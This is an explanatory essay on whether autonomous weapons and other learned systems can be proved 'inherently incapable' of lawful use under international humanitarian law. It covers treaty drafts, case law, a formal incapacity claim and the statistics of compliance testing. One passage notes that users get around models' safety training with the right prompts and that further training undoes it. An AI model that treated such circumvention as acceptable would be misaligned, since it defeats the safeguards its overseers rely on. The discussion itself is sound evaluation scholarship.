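# Can a learned system be shown to be inherently incapable of compliant behaviour?

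## The rule against systems that cannot be used lawfully

Draft international rules on autonomous weapons would prohibit "in all circumstances" the use of any system that is "inherently indiscriminate", "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", or "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with" international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The wording comes from the *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), a forum in Geneva where states have argued for years about weapons that pick and strike targets on their own.

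A state that wants to apply this rule to a particular weapon must show that the weapon has no lawful use. Evidence that it has gone wrong, even often, is not enough. For an unguided rocket, the state can base its argument on physics. Many newer weapons contain software that was trained on data, and nobody wrote down how that software behaves. It is much less clear what a state could base the argument on for these weapons.

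### Learned systems, autonomous weapons and the duties of an attacker

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. To build a system that picks out tanks in camera images, for example, engineers collect labelled pictures and feed them through a large mathematical function. A training procedure adjusts the function's numbers, called weights, after each error until the answers mostly match the labels. There may be millions or billions of weights, and once training stops they determine how the system turns an input into an output. An inspector who opens the file that stores them will find numbers but no written rule such as "hold fire at ambulances".

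Autonomy is separate from learning. The definition that states adopted in September 2026, which the legal scholar Aurel Sari examines in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result and no intervention by a human operator. It does not mention learning. In a separate working paper, Sari (2026) lists existing weapons that need no operator input during an engagement, including the Phalanx gun, which has guarded warships since about 1980, and the Israeli Harpy and HAROP, flying munitions that circle over an area until they find a target. The prohibition applies to both hand-programmed and learned systems, and learning only makes it harder to tell whether a particular system is prohibited.

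The word "capable" in that definition was deliberate. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's last sitting before adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that the word governs the whole definition, and that neither the purpose of a design nor its primary function matters. One demonstration of what a system can do is therefore enough to bring it under the rules, but no single demonstration can bring it under the prohibition, which requires that nobody can use it lawfully. EJIL: Talk! adds that in a network of sensors, analytical software and launchers, the nodes that spot, validate and strike a target may change with the circumstances, so the combination that counts as the weapon may not be knowable in advance. Anyone who wants to prove that such a system has no lawful use must first specify which combination they mean.

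Three duties decide whether a use is lawful. Annexed to Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom, and the United States' *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) is a compact statement of them:

- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and other military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: the civilian harm they expect must not be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" they anticipate.
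- Precautions in attack: they must take the steps that are practicable at the time to spare civilians, such as moving the hour of a strike or giving a warning.

All of these rules bind people. The GGE on LAWS draft says that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Strictly, then, it is the commander, not the weapon, who complies or fails to comply, by using the weapon at a particular place and time under particular restrictions. This is why the rule is about weapons that cannot be *used* in compliance. A targeting system that confuses buses with troop carriers may still have a lawful use on a stretch of open sea, where there are no buses. Lawyers dispute whether some lawful use of this kind exists for every autonomous weapon, in which case the rule would prohibit none of them.

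### Where the rule comes from

"Indiscriminate by nature" is lawyers' shorthand for Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article lists three kinds of indiscriminate attack: attacks not directed at a specific military objective, attacks using a method or means of combat that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", and attacks using a method or means whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. It describes all three as "of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians or civilian objects without distinction". The usual example of a weapon that cannot be directed precisely enough is the German V-2 rocket, which its crews could aim at a city but hardly at a factory. A released disease is an example of a weapon whose effects cannot be limited. However, Article 51(4) is a rule about attacks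 and does not list any weapons.

The clause on superfluous injury has a separate history and protects fighters. *Rule 70. Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury*, part of the International Committee of the Red Cross's study of customary law, records it as a norm in both international and non-international conflicts. It matters little for learned systems, since the wound depends far more on the warhead than on the software.

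In 1996 the International Court of Justice shifted the emphasis from the attack to the weapon. Answering a question from the UN General Assembly about nuclear arms, the court held that states must never use weapons "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". The phrase is figurative when applied to a bomb, which distinguishes nothing, but close to literal for software that sorts camera images into targets and non-targets. Engineers can measure how well such software sorts them.

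After stating the rule, the court found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of armed conflict, but said it could not conclude with certainty that every use would break that law. Some states had argued that a low-yield weapon might be lawful against, for example, warships on the high seas. The court said that none of these states had described the precise circumstances of such a use, so it had no sufficient basis to rule on the argument. The judges split seven to seven on the central question, and the president's casting vote carried a finding that use would "generally" be unlawful. The finding left open an exception for extreme self-defence in which a state's survival is at stake. The court's refusal to find lawful use impossible, even for the most destructive weapon ever built and without a precise account of a lawful use, makes it harder to argue that a drone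 cannot be used lawfully.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was more willing to call a weapon indiscriminate, and it helped that the judges had a particular attack to examine. Milan Martić, a leader of the self-declared Serb republic in Croatia, had ordered rocket fire on Zagreb on 2 and 3 May 1995, which killed seven people and injured more than two hundred. The rockets were unguided M-87 Orkans, each carrying 288 bomblets. The crews fired them from about fifty kilometres, the limit of their range, where an Orkan could miss by roughly a kilometre in any direction. In 2007 the trial judges called the Orkan an indiscriminate weapon, concluding that it was incapable of hitting specific targets because of its characteristics and "the firing range in this specific instance".

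That finding applies to the rocket at that range. The Orkan scatters less when fired from closer in, and the tribunal did not rule on a single launcher aimed at a barracks in empty country. The proof was also short, because the judges needed little more than the rocket's dispersion and the size of a city block. Nobody can look up an equivalent figure for a learned system.

The current wording took shape under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms such as mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons. The expert group belongs to this convention and works by consensus, so any state can block a text. According to an annex to the six states' draft articles, the group concluded in 2019 that an autonomous weapon "must not be used" if it is inherently indiscriminate, if its nature is to cause superfluous injury, or if it is "otherwise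 incapable of being used" in line with IHL's requirements and principles. The word "otherwise" makes the two older categories examples of incapacity and leaves a third, open category for whatever else might rule out lawful use.

The six states gave that open category a narrow reading in 2023. Their first draft article addresses systems that "cannot, under any circumstances, be used in compliance with IHL". It prohibits weapons designed to target civilians or spread terror among them, to conduct engagements that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, or to conduct engagements for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. Each prohibition depends on what the weapon is meant to do or is certain to do, so none covers a targeting model that unintentionally picks the wrong vehicle one time in five. But the same article also requires states to develop only weapons whose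 effects in attack are "capable of being anticipated and controlled" as the circumstances of use demand, and the inaccurate model could well fail that requirement.

In resolution 80/57, the United Nations General Assembly reaffirmed the plain version of the rule: any weapon, including an autonomous one, that "cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law must not be used". States have little to gain from opposing this rule, but it is difficult to find a weapon to which it applies.

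### The two prohibitions in the December 2025 draft

The rolling text of December 2025 opens with a warning that no part of it has reached consensus until every part has. It contains two prohibitions that are easy to confuse. Box III(1), quoted at the start, prohibits weapons incapable of lawful use (the "incapacity ban"). Box III(2) prohibits the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires "in the circumstances of their use" (the "foreseeability ban").

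The incapacity ban depends on the nature of the system, so it covers either all uses of a system or none. A system that has even one lawful use falls outside it. The two drafts use similar phrases for different purposes, which can mislead. In the December draft, "in all circumstances" modifies the prohibition, so no emergency excuses the use of a banned weapon. In the six states' draft, "under any circumstances" modifies the incapacity, so a weapon is banned only if it could never be used lawfully. The December draft does not attach such a phrase to "incapable", although the word alone seems to mean much the same.

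The foreseeability ban concerns what users can foresee and contain at a given place and time. It derives from the part of Article 51(4) on effects that an attacker cannot limit. The ban adds that effects must be "anticipated", and for learned systems this matters more than whether they can be limited.

Suppose a loitering munition carries a vision model trained on pictures of desert. After long trials in empty desert, its users send it against an armoured convoy in the same terrain, with good grounds to expect that it will hit only the convoy. They then consider sending the same munition, with the same weights, over a town in snow. Nobody knows how the model classifies vehicles in snow. The foreseeability ban forbids the second attack even if the model would classify them perfectly, because the users cannot tell whether it would. The incapacity ban does not apply to the munition in either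 place, because the desert use remains lawful.

A gap in what people know about a system leaves it lawful under the incapacity ban, since nobody has shown that every use fails, but the same gap is the ground for prohibition under the foreseeability ban. If a system's effects were unforeseeable in every setting in which anyone could use it, both bans would apply, because each use would break the foreseeability ban and the system would have no lawful use left.

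The consequences also differed. Box III(4) of the GGE on LAWS draft called on states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that "cannot be used in compliance with IHL", apart from the minimum needed for training and countermeasures, which they would later have to destroy. Such measures make sense when a weapon is defective wherever it is used, but it would make no sense to scrap the imagined munition over a problem limited to one snowbound town.

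### The Red Cross's case against unpredictable weapons

The strongest institutional advocate of the foreseeability ban is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In 2021 it recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC reasons that once someone activates such a weapon, its sensors and software determine what it strikes, when and where. The user does not choose the specific target and may not know it. Yet distinction and proportionality require people to judge, before and during the attack, who is likely to be hit and how much harm the attack will do. A user who cannot foresee the effects has no basis for those judgements, so the attack is indiscriminate in the established sense, whatever it hits.

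In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the foreseeability ban, by then paragraph 32 of a draft report, and a paragraph that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It argued that these provisions together reflect and put into operation the existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. On this view, the foreseeability ban only spells out what existing law already requires of a weapon that contains software.

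In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the debate on 3 September, a representative of Nottingham University complained that the draft left these four similar terms undefined, and offered definitions. Traceability means keeping and being able to reconstruct a record of inputs, outputs and behaviour. Reliability is the probability that the weapon functions correctly. Predictability is the ability to anticipate its outputs and behaviour under foreseeable conditions of use, and explainability is the ability to understand those outputs and behaviour. A more reliable system can be less predictable. A sensor that fails on one vehicle in ten, always and only in fog, is not very reliable, but its users know not to use it in fog. A sensor that fails once in a thousand times for reasons nobody can find is far more reliable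 but less predictable, because a commander in front of a crowded street cannot anticipate when it will fail.

The ICRC did not think that the foreseeability ban was enough. It asked for an outright prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, and for a rule confining the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus used temporarily by soldiers, which, unlike a tank, may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. It found it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which weapons aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of violations. A significant risk falls well short of incapacity, which may be why the ICRC wanted a separate prohibition on these weapons instead of relying on the incapacity ban.

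The United States had what its delegate called technical concerns about paragraph 32, including that it overlapped with the incapacity ban in paragraph 31 and with the general duty in paragraph 34 to use these weapons lawfully. The objection has some force for paragraph 34, because a commander who cannot foresee the effects of an attack can hardly assess its proportionality, and so already breaks the general duty. It is weaker for paragraph 31, because the munition over the snowbound town falls under only one of the two bans. The American position is also a little hard to reconcile with the 2023 draft articles, which the United States co-sponsored and which contain a provision close to paragraph 32.

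### What states adopted in 2026

The December wording is not final, and one of its two prohibitions was removed in the last week of negotiation, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the morning of 3 September the chair, in den Bosch, circulated a revised report without the paragraph on manufacture, stockpiling and transfer. According to the United Nations transcript of that sitting, some delegations could not accept "shall", which implies treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations, so he removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations. Cuba, Germany, Chile, New Zealand and others regretted the removal. The same revision also dropped the requirement of explainability.

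That afternoon the delegates discussed the ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Russia wanted to replace "prohibited in all circumstances" with "must not be used", and said the change was stylistic and did not affect the meaning. India leaned the same way. Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru wanted to keep the word "prohibited" because they favour a two-tier instrument that bans some systems outright and regulates the others. Norway's delegate conceded that the two versions mean more or less the same thing. The United States accepted the substance and asked only for "that" in place of "which". According to the United Nations transcript, no delegate objected to the idea that a weapon incapable of lawful use is off limits, or asked how to identify one.

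The group seems to have adopted Russia's verb, "must". At the last sitting before adoption, on 4 September, Turkey's delegate listed paragraphs 31 and 32 among the formulations "expressed as must", though they had not been worded that way the day before. If so, the group returned to the verb it had used in 2019. Turkey added that it read every such "must" as a reference to obligations a state already has. It is less certain that the foreseeability ban survived. The paragraph on legal reviews was number 38 on 3 September and number 37 a day later, so another of the earlier paragraphs had been removed or merged with a neighbouring one. The United Nations transcript of the sitting does not show which. Since the United States had pressed for significant changes to paragraphs 32 and 33, the December text of Box III(2) is best treated as a draft that states debated, not as language they agreed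 on.

The group adopted its report, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus that evening. When in den Bosch presented it the following week, he listed prohibitions among its contents. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that preparatory meeting, records Austria's delegate describing the outcome as well below expectations, with important paragraphs deleted and fundamental changes brought by a few delegations at the last minute. At the same meeting, Russia saw no convincing argument for any additional prohibition. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect the full breadth of progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. A post at the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, judged that the report does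 little more than reiterate existing IHL, which is clearly true of the incapacity ban.

The next decision was up to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). Support for a treaty had grown by then. In September 2025, forty-two states had called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above seventy. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal force undecided. This goes further than the old mandate to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, but the result could still be anything from a binding protocol to a political declaration, and any one state can hold it up.

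Until then, the incapacity ban binds states under existing law, through Additional Protocol I for its parties and through customary law for the rest. The negotiators have kept its key word, "incapable", almost unchanged since 2019, but they did not define it in either the 2019 conclusion or the December draft.

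## What has to be proved

To show that a weapon is "incapable" of lawful use, a state first has to decide which uses count, how often the weapon may go wrong, and in what range of situations. It can then state the claim in one line, which also works for a chatbot or a medical program under a similar rule.

### The incapacity claim

A permitted configuration is one allowed way of setting up and using a system, including its instructions, any added software, the place of use and the human supervision. Let C be the set of all permitted configurations. For each configuration c in C, let p(c) be the probability that the system acts lawfully in a situation picked at random from those it would meet in that use. Let ε be the tolerated failure rate, so that 1 − ε is the compliance threshold. The system is incapable of compliance if

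p(c) < 1 − ε for every c in C.

This is the incapacity claim. A much weaker claim is that the system sometimes fails:

p(c) < 1 for at least one c in C.

One confirmed violation proves the weaker claim that a system can fail to comply, which is true of nearly every system and probably of most armies. Violations alone cannot prove that a system is inherently incapable of complying while some configurations remain untried, because one of those might comply, and a single compliant configuration refutes the claim.

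Showing that a configuration works takes more than one lawful strike, though. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a system that completes a task once has conclusively shown that it can do at least that much. This is reasonable for a task like finding a security flaw, where one success may be enough to do damage. But compliance is a rate, and one lucky success is little evidence of a rate. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every word at random. It will eventually answer any given question correctly, but nobody would conclude that it can answer questions. Likewise, a munition that dives at random objects will sometimes hit a tank, but this doesn't show that it can comply.

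An invented example shows how the parts of the claim interact. Suppose an army owns a loitering munition that hunts tanks, and suppose that everyone knows these figures exactly:

| Configuration | Encounters that end lawfully | Enemy tanks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Town, no human approval | 80% | 70% |
| Open desert, no human approval | 98% | 70% |
| Open desert, operator approves each strike | 99.5% | 60% |
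| Anywhere, trigger disconnected | 100% | 0% |

If the law tolerates failure in 1% of encounters, the threshold is 99%. The munition meets it in the desert under supervision, which refutes the incapacity claim. If the law tolerates 5%, the munition also meets the threshold in the desert without supervision. If it tolerates only 0.1%, the munition meets the threshold only with its trigger disconnected.

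Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that IHL contains no numerical standard for telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, so the right value of ε can't be looked up. They also found that the acceptable level of accuracy depends on context. A 2% error rate might be tolerable where a mistake would probably leave a crater in the sand, but intolerable beside a market. So ε may have to vary with the configuration.

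It seems best to read ε as the error rate at which a reasonable commander could still choose this weapon for this attack. This does not make ε a quota of permitted crimes, because the law judges a commander on what was known at the time of the decision. Hitting a bus by mistake does not by itself make an attack unlawful.

Adding configurations to C or raising ε can only make the incapacity claim harder to prove. Someone who wants to show that a weapon is incapable therefore benefits from a short list of uses and a strict (low) threshold. Much of the argument about autonomous weapons is about which uses belong on that list.

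### What "inherent" holds fixed

The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch (2020) proposes a treaty that would prohibit systems that pose fundamental problems "by their nature—rather than by the manner of their use". This distinction is easy to draw for an unguided rocket, whose nature is its motor, fins and warhead. For a learned system, it can be drawn in at least three places, which lead to different conclusions about whether a problem comes from the system's nature or its use.

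The philosophers Harding and Sharadin faced the same problem with language models. They identify a model with its architecture and weights, which together fix the function it computes. Everything else, including the prompt, the method of picking the next word, and the filters on inputs and outputs, counts as a background condition. They call this choice largely conventional, and suggest as a rule of thumb that it makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation. Further training changes the weights, so on their view it produces a new model.

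If a regulator follows them and holds only the trained model fixed, all four rows of the table describe one system, and C also contains every filter, map boundary and supervision scheme that the rules allow. To prove incapacity, the regulator must show that none of these would make compliant behaviour possible. Even a crude addition, such as a satellite-navigation lock that stops the munition from arming near a town, may defeat the proof.

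Harding and Sharadin discuss a filter that catches every harmful output. They argue that the model behind it keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, but the combination of model and filter lacks that ability. They compare the model to a vase in thick bubble wrap, which is still breakable although nobody can break it at the moment. For compliance, by contrast, the bare model may be unable to comply while the model with its filter complies easily. Whether the system is inherently incapable of compliance therefore depends on whether the filter is part of the weapon or part of how people use it.

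A regulator could instead hold the architecture and sensors fixed and let the weights vary. Retraining then counts as another configuration, so a bad set of weights doesn't prove inherent incapability, because a better set might exist. The regulator would have to find a defect that no training could repair. If a munition detects people only as patches of heat, for example, no choice of weights will let it recognise a white flag. This is the closest a learned system comes to the rocket, because the argument depends on what the sensor can register. Human Rights Watch would extend its ban to systems that represent people by weight, heat or sound, although its stated reasons are human dignity and the risk of discrimination, not missing information.

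The narrowest option is to hold fixed the whole product as sold, with its weights, sensors, filters and manual. C then shrinks to the uses that the manual allows, and testers might cover a good part of them. But the finding would be of little use, because the manufacturer could create a new product the next day by changing one page of the manual or updating the software.

For a rule about use, one compromise is to define the system as whatever the user cannot change and treat the rest as configuration. Harding and Sharadin do roughly this for commercial chatbots, where the customer controls the prompt and the developer controls everything else. This works less well for armies, which may own the source code. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observe that anyone who can build a nearly autonomous weapon with a human override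 can probably reprogram it to work without the human.

Their observation also bears on the third row of the table, where an operator approves each strike. The definition that states adopted in 2026 depends on what a weapon is capable of, so the munition would seem to remain an autonomous weapon even under supervision. If C includes supervised use, almost any autonomous weapon with an approval button has a lawful use, provided the operator is good enough. If C excludes it, a state could find the munition incapable of compliant behaviour even though the state has a safe way to use it. Anderson and colleagues add that whether a supervised weapon is autonomous in practice depends on its staffing and its operators' training. If an exhausted operator approves every strike, the case in the third row becomes the case in the second, even though the munition is unchanged.

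### Compliance by doing nothing

A system can satisfy most prohibitions, including the bans on attacking civilians and on causing excessive harm, by abstaining, which means declining to act or answer. A munition with a disconnected trigger never violates them, and neither does a chatbot that declines every question. If abstention counted as compliance, every system with an off switch would be capable of compliance.

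The incapacity claim therefore needs a minimum of usefulness. Let u(c) be the share of its job that the system does in configuration c, and let m be the smallest share that counts as doing the job. The full claim is then:

for every c in C, either p(c) < 1 − ε or u(c) < m.

The proof must show that no permitted configuration is both lawful enough and useful enough. The treaty language supports setting the minimum usefulness, m, above zero, since it refers to weapons incapable of being *used* lawfully, and a munition that cannot go off is not being used as a weapon. It does not specify how far above zero m should be.

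The choice of m matters for the invented munition. With ε at 1%, only the supervised desert configuration is both lawful enough and of any use, and it stops 60% of tanks. The munition therefore has a lawful use if m is 50%, but if m is 65% it has none and the ban applies. This is slightly perverse, because an army that expects more of its weapons makes them easier to prohibit. A manufacturer could also make a weapon harder to ban by advertising a very modest purpose. One defensible floor for m is the level of effectiveness below which no commander would choose to take the weapon.

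Most systems that abstain do so only in some cases. Targeting software typically scores how likely each object is to be a tank, and engineers choose the cutoff above which the munition attacks. Raising the cutoff usually means fewer mistakes but more missed tanks. A high enough cutoff may bring the munition up to the compliance threshold. The question is then how useful the munition still is, and for some tasks a limit on that usefulness can be proved. Abstaining can itself break a rule that requires action. For example, where the law requires a warning before an attack, failing to give one is a violation.

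### Unable to comply, or able but not disposed to

Suppose the munition attacks farm trucks because engineers set the score required for an attack too low. It could have spared the trucks at a higher setting, so its record shows a disposition to attack them, not an inability to tell them from tanks. Civilians die in either case, but only an inability supports the incapacity claim.

People who test AI systems often conflate the two. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, criticises evaluations for treating scores as measurements of capability without specifying what capability means. Harding and Sharadin try to define it, starting from what they take to be most engineers' working assumption, that a model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X. If X is "act lawfully" and the background conditions are the permitted configurations, then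 "the model can do X" is exactly the denial of the basic incapacity claim.

They think this definition is too broad, because a model can succeed by coincidence. Their example is Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. But Kevin may have memorised these particular vases, or he may only be sorting them by condition, if the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Similarly, a language model told to reply "57" to everything will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but this is no evidence that it can add.

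To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin add a condition. A model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to. By "tries" they mean that aiming at X is the best explanation of the model's output, not that it has a will. One way to test for trying is to change the input. If the model is really adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. An evaluator discards answers that fail this test and counts successes among the rest, under several sets of background conditions.

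The same test would work on a munition that spares ambulances. Engineers could check that it attacks an armoured car of the same colour put in the ambulance's place, and that it still spares the ambulance when filmed from another angle. If it spares everything white, it spares ambulances only because of their colour.

It is less obvious whether this matters under the ban. Harding and Sharadin concede that an auctioneer could sensibly employ Kevin if Kevin had memorised every vase that came in, since he would have the ability the job requires. By the same reasoning, a munition that spares white vehicles has a lawful use wherever all the ambulances are white and none of the tanks are, so it escapes the incapacity ban. The coincidence is still a good reason not to trust the munition anywhere else, but that concern falls under the foreseeability ban.

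The distinction between trying and succeeding does help with dispositions. Developers often train language models on human ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which makes the models produce hate speech much less often. Harding and Sharadin argue that most of these models can still produce it, because the method changes the weights relatively little, users get around it with the right prompt, and a little further training undoes it. On their account, the training changes how often a model tries to produce hate speech, not how well it does when it tries. Likewise, a system that breaks the law every day may be able to comply and need only a different instruction.

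Their paper ends with a hard case in which training has worked perfectly, so that no prompt could ever get the model to try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would produce it if it tried, yet most people would say that it no longer can. Harding and Sharadin admit that this is a problem for their definition, and suggest adding that an ability requires some action that is practically available to the model.

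The incapacity claim concerns only results, so proving it does not require distinguishing an inability to comply from a disposition not to. Suppose a system would comply if it tried, but no configuration in C makes it try. Then p(c) is below the threshold for every c in C, and the system is incapable. This result holds only for the chosen C. If C allowed retraining, and retraining would change the disposition, the same system would be capable.

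In practice it is hard to tell whether a model failed a test because it lacks a capability or because it has the capability and did not use it. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists this as an unsolved problem, along with how to prove that a model lacks a capability without trying every possible input.

### The weapons dispute

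Campaigners have made something like the incapacity claim about autonomous weapons since before governments began discussing them in Geneva. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that fully autonomous weapons would not be consistent with IHL. A summary of the report on the website of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to launch in 2013, states more bluntly that robots with complete autonomy "would be incapable of meeting" the law's standards.

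The argument about distinction is that telling a fighter from a civilian often requires judging a person's intent. *Losing Humanity* gives the hypothetical example of a mother running towards a soldier and shouting at her children to stop playing with toy guns. A human soldier could recognise her fear and hold fire, while a machine might see two armed people and a third charging at it. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) adds that fighters now commonly hide among civilians, so tone of voice, facial expression and body language may be the only ways to tell them apart.

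For proportionality, the argument depends on timing. The accepted test is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack, but a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon does not yet know what it will attack or who will be nearby. *Making the Case* argues that the decision to deploy such a weapon is not the decision to attack. On this view, no human is exercising judgement at the moment of the attack, and the machine is incapable of it. A programmer could not supply that judgement in advance either, because the situations that might arise are endless.

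Part of this is dated, because it describes machines that people program situation by situation, and a learned system does not work that way. *Making the Case* is also more careful than the 2012 slogan, saying that the weapons would "likely be unable to comply reliably". That is a forecast about p(c), and better technology could falsify it. The point about the reasonable commander is harder to rebut, because it does not depend on accuracy. If the law requires a human judgement at the moment of attack, no configuration of an unsupervised weapon can comply. The 27 legal experts whom Bruun and colleagues brought together in Stockholm in 2022 had not settled whether the limits on relying on machines come from the law or only from the current state of the technology. Bruun and colleagues urged states to specify which they mean.

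Opponents of a ban reply that autonomous weapons can be used where there are no civilians. In *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.'s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Groves (2015) argues that campaigners must show that every use of these weapons would cause excessive civilian casualties. His main counterexample is an autonomous weapon that patrols a no-fly zone. No civilian aircraft may enter, and the weapon recognises enemy aircraft by their profile, heat and speed, so Groves puts the risk of excessive civilian casualties at zero. He also mentions tanks in remote deserts, warships far from shipping lanes and enemy submarines. One existing weapon he cites is the British Brimstone missile, which searches for armoured vehicles that match a stored signature and ignores cars and buses.

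Zero is too optimistic, since an airliner with a broken radio can still stray into a no-fly zone. But Groves needs only one configuration that reaches the compliance threshold and has some military use, and the no-fly zone looks like a good candidate. The timing argument is also weaker there, because a commander who approves a two-hour patrol over closed airspace can foresee most of what matters, which is not true over a city.

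Even this example would fail under one reading of the law. IHL forbids weapons that users cannot direct at a "specific military objective", and some of the experts in Stockholm took this to mean one particular target. A weapon sent to attack any aircraft that fits a profile would then be unlawful everywhere, regardless of its accuracy. Other experts thought a class of targets is specific enough. The strict reading would also seem to make the Phalanx gun unlawful, because it fires at whatever missile approaches the ship, so states with navies are unlikely to accept that reading.

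Anderson and colleagues conclude that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful, a position close to that of Groves but with more concessions. They accept that distinction would be very difficult for a fully autonomous system in a city where fighters and civilians mix, and that nobody knows whether engineers will ever program proportionality for such places. They note that many military lawyers doubt whether human soldiers can really apply the proportionality test either. Over the open ocean, however, a weapon with only a modest ability to tell civilians from fighters could comply with the law.

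Human Rights Watch anticipated this reply in *Making the Case*, writing that "one can almost always describe a hypothetical situation" in which a condemned weapon would be lawful. Supporters of cluster munitions used to describe a lone military target in an empty desert, but armies then used the weapons in populated parts of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Human Rights Watch argues that once a weapon is stockpiled, its use rarely stays within such limits. In *Heed the Call* (2018), it added that restricting autonomous weapons to certain locations would not stop them from spreading to people with little regard for human life. The ICRC (2026) similarly worries that autonomous weapons that target people could end up being used in law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

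Taken literally, none of this helps to prove incapacity. Adding Lebanese towns and police raids to C does not remove the desert and the no-fly zone, and one working configuration is enough to disprove incapacity. The argument is much better if each member of C is a whole pattern of use, covering everything an army does with a weapon from purchase to disposal. "Desert only" then does not belong in C, because armies promise that pattern and do not keep to it. Suppose half the invented munitions end up over towns and half over open desert, all without supervision. On average, 89% of their encounters end lawfully, far below a threshold of 99%.

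So the two sides could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about the munition, because they differ over which uses belong in C. Groves includes any use that a commander could choose. Human Rights Watch includes only what armies are likely to do. Anderson and colleagues fall in between, since they judge a weapon by "the uses for which it was designed", or its normal uses. On their test, a robot built for street fighting that fails in streets could be indiscriminate by nature even if it would be harmless at sea. Yet they support the test with a passage from the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein about weapons that cannot maintain distinction "in any set of circumstances", which is the more permissive standard that Groves applies.

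Groves has the stronger argument if the rule uses the word "incapable". Armies that dropped cluster munitions on towns could have chosen not to, and the fact that people will probably misuse a weapon doesn't mean they are unable to use it properly. The precedent also counts against relying on the incapacity ban, because the states that gave up cluster munitions did so through a separate treaty. Human Rights Watch can fairly answer that a rule will protect very few civilians if any conceivable lawful use satisfies it, but that is a reason to write a different rule.

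Campaigners have largely moved in that direction. The 2020 treaty proposal would prohibit systems that always select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", whether or not they comply with existing law. Under the proposal, limits on where and for how long a weapon operates contribute to such control, so a short patrol over closed airspace might partly satisfy the requirement. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) warned that the growing focus on legal compliance could lead states to neglect human control, and called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. To apply that prohibition, a state would have to establish what a weapon targets but would not need to estimate p(c).

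## What testing can establish

A state that relies on the incapacity ban needs to estimate p(c), the probability that a system acts lawfully in a given configuration. It can do this directly by running the system many times in that configuration and counting its failures. Elementary statistics then puts limits on the true failure rate, q = 1 − p(c). These limits can be tight for one configuration tested under realistic conditions, but they do not carry over to untested configurations.

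### Showing that a configuration complies

Suppose the invented loitering munition goes through n test encounters, each with the same probability q of ending unlawfully, and that no result affects another. The probability that none of them ends unlawfully is (1 − q)^n.

Suppose it does, and its owners want to conclude that q is at most 1%. A sceptic can reply that a worse munition got lucky. If q were exactly 1%, the chance of that luck would be 0.99^n, and for a larger q it would be smaller still. The owners therefore choose n so that such luck is rare, by convention no more than 5%:

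0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

Testers need 299 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a munition fails no more than 1% of the time. This confidence level means that a munition with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that a munition that passes has a 95% probability of complying, because that also depends on how plausible compliance was before the test.

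For small failure rates, the number of clean trials is roughly 3 divided by the tolerated rate:

| Tolerated failure rate | Clean trials needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
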